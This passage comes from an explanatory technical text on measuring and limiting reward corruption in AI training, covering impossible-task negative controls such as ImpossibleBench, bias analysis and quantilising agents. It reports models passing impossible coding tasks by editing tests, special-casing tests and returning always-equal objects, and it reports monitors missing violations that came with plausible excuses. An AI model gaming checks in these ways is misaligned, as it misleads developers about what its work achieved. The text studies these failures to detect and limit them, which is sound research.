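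The estimate is wrong if clicking and pressing are related in some other way. People tricked into clicking by a misleading headline may be more annoyed than people who scrolled past, and so more likely to press the button. Clicks would then look less trustworthy than they are. If these users pressed at twice the rate of other dissatisfied users, the true false-positive rate would be about 18% instead of the estimated 30%.

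Training a system on the estimated value also gives it an incentive to influence the anchor. The system could lower the number of presses by showing better posts, or by changing what users object to, as it did with Bob and the conspiracy theories. Milli and colleagues assessed their estimates qualitatively because they had no direct measure of value to compare them with.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

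A negative control is a case in which researchers know that the true effect is zero. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, urged epidemiologists to use them, as laboratory biologists routinely do. In a well-known example, Jackson and colleagues found that older people vaccinated against flu had 0.56 times the risk of death of unvaccinated older people during the flu season. Before the season began, when the vaccine could have prevented hardly any deaths, the ratio was 0.39. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, so at least part of the apparent benefit was bias.

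The bias in that example was confounding, but a negative control can also expose a faulty measurement. For a reward channel, a negative control is a task that no honest solution can pass. The true success rate p is then zero, so the observed rate f + Jp equals f. Every pass is a false positive, so the developers can count false positives without judging any outputs.

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the one-off version, they altered a single expected result. In the conflicting version, they added a test that contradicts an existing one, so no ordinary program can pass both. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. The models could edit the test files and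 had up to ten attempts.

The table shows how often three models passed the conflicting version of SWE-bench.

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict instructions, with a way to report a faulty task and quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | A much smaller reduction than for the other two |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are shorter. Instructions mattered even more on LiveCodeBench. In the conflicting version, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% of tasks under loose instructions, but under strict ones GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 passed 33%.

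To pass, Claude models mostly edited the tests, which is tampering. OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, which is gaming. Some solutions returned an object that counted as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeded. Making the test files read-only stopped the editing but not the other methods. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero, but the models then did worse on the original benchmark.

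Newer models still pass impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model passed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These figures are not directly comparable with the rates above because the tasks and prompts differ.

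Negative controls can also show what training has taught a model. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded hacking. The model's pass rate rose from 3% to 38% on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, but only slightly on the impossible SWE-bench tasks. A developer who had used only the SWE-bench tasks could have missed most of the change.

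A negative control is useful only if it has the same source of bias as the case of interest. Zhong and colleagues found that, averaged across models, 83% of attempts passed the original SWE-bench tasks and 38% passed the conflicting ones. If incorrect solutions to the original tasks also pass 38% of the time and no correct solution fails, the true success rate is (0.83 − 0.38)/0.62, or about 73%. But agents may cheat more when honest work keeps failing the tests. Allowing repeated attempts raised the average pass rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

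The control itself can also be faulty. Zhong and colleagues ran each altered SWE-bench task once with the original correct solution and once with no solution, and removed any task where either run passed. This eliminated 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because those have no standard solutions, so some faulty ones may remain.

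Impossible tasks also provide labelled examples for testing monitors, because every pass is a known violation. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 86% to 89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Some of the solutions they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as staying compatible with older code.

### How large would the error have to be?

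If developers cannot estimate an error rate, they can ask how high it would have to be to change their conclusion. Epidemiologists call this quantitative bias analysis. Suppose a checker passes 52% of a model's outputs before training and 64% afterwards. Before training, the error rates were f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, so the true success rate was 60%. The developers assume m has stayed the same but do not know whether the model has learned to produce wrong answers that pass.

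| False-positive rate after training | True success rate after training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 68% |
| 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 20% |

The model has improved only if the false-positive rate is now below 0.4. Judging how likely that is requires outside evidence. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 is conceivable even without tampering, because the false-positive rate of the judge that Zhou and colleagues tested differed by more than 0.3 between two models. If the developers had found that wrong answers almost never passed on closely matched impossible tasks, they could be more confident that the model had improved.

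The analysis requires a plausible range for the unknown rate. Without one, the observed 64% is compatible with any true success rate from 0% to 80%, even if m is exactly 0.2. Some analysts assign a probability to each value in the range and report the resulting spread of conclusions. That spread depends on the assigned probabilities, which they cannot estimate from the observed rewards.

### Choosing at random among good options

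The designers can also limit the harm from an unknown error by changing how the agent chooses. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring option will choose one with a badly inflated score if it exists. A quantilising agent chooses at random among high-scoring options, and most of these may have accurate scores.

In the simplest version that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose there are 100 states, at most one is corrupt, and δ is 0.9. They assume that high rewards are common, which here means at least 10 states pass the threshold. The agent then has at least a 90% chance of picking an uncorrupted state, where it earns at least 0.9 per step. Its average reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so its regret is at most 0.19.

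In general, if at most q of the |S| states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/|S|), and the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the regret bound is about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, the agent that maximises observed reward and the Bayesian agent can both have regret close to 1. Like the decoupled-feedback theorem, the guarantee requires a limit on the number of corrupt states, but it needs no second source of feedback.

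Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld with 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal squares, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty squares gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
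| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The Q-learning agent took a random action 10% of the time but still spent almost all its time on the corrupt square. Softmax Q-learning, which favours high-scoring actions without always choosing the best, did little better. So quantilising helps because of where it adds randomness.

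The results with one goal are weaker than the theory suggests. Empty squares fall below all three thresholds, so the agent chooses between the goal and the corrupt square. Choosing each equally often would average 0.45, so with a δ of 0.5 or 0.8 the agent must have settled on the corrupt square far more than half the time. The regret guarantee does not apply here because too few squares have high rewards. Even with four goals, the results varied widely between runs because an agent that happens to pick the corrupt square stays there.

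Quantilising gives up little observed reward when honest options score nearly as well as corrupt ones. In the boat race, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent could choose among many winning routes by giving up about 20% of its observed reward. Quantilising does not help if most high-scoring options exploit the same fault, since many routes may lead to the same corrupt state and choosing among them at random still leads there. The general version of the agent therefore samples among policies that earn their rewards in different states, though Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues consider it impractical to compute.

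*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposed sampling from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. Suppose a language model tampers in one output in 1,000, and the developers choose at random from the highest-scoring tenth of its outputs. Even if every tampered output falls in that tenth, the chance of choosing one is only 1 in 100. With best-of-n sampling, that chance approaches 1 as n grows if tampering always scores highest. Sampling from the top tenth can also fail if training has already made tampering common, because tampered outputs can fill the entire top tenth once they make up a tenth of all outputs.
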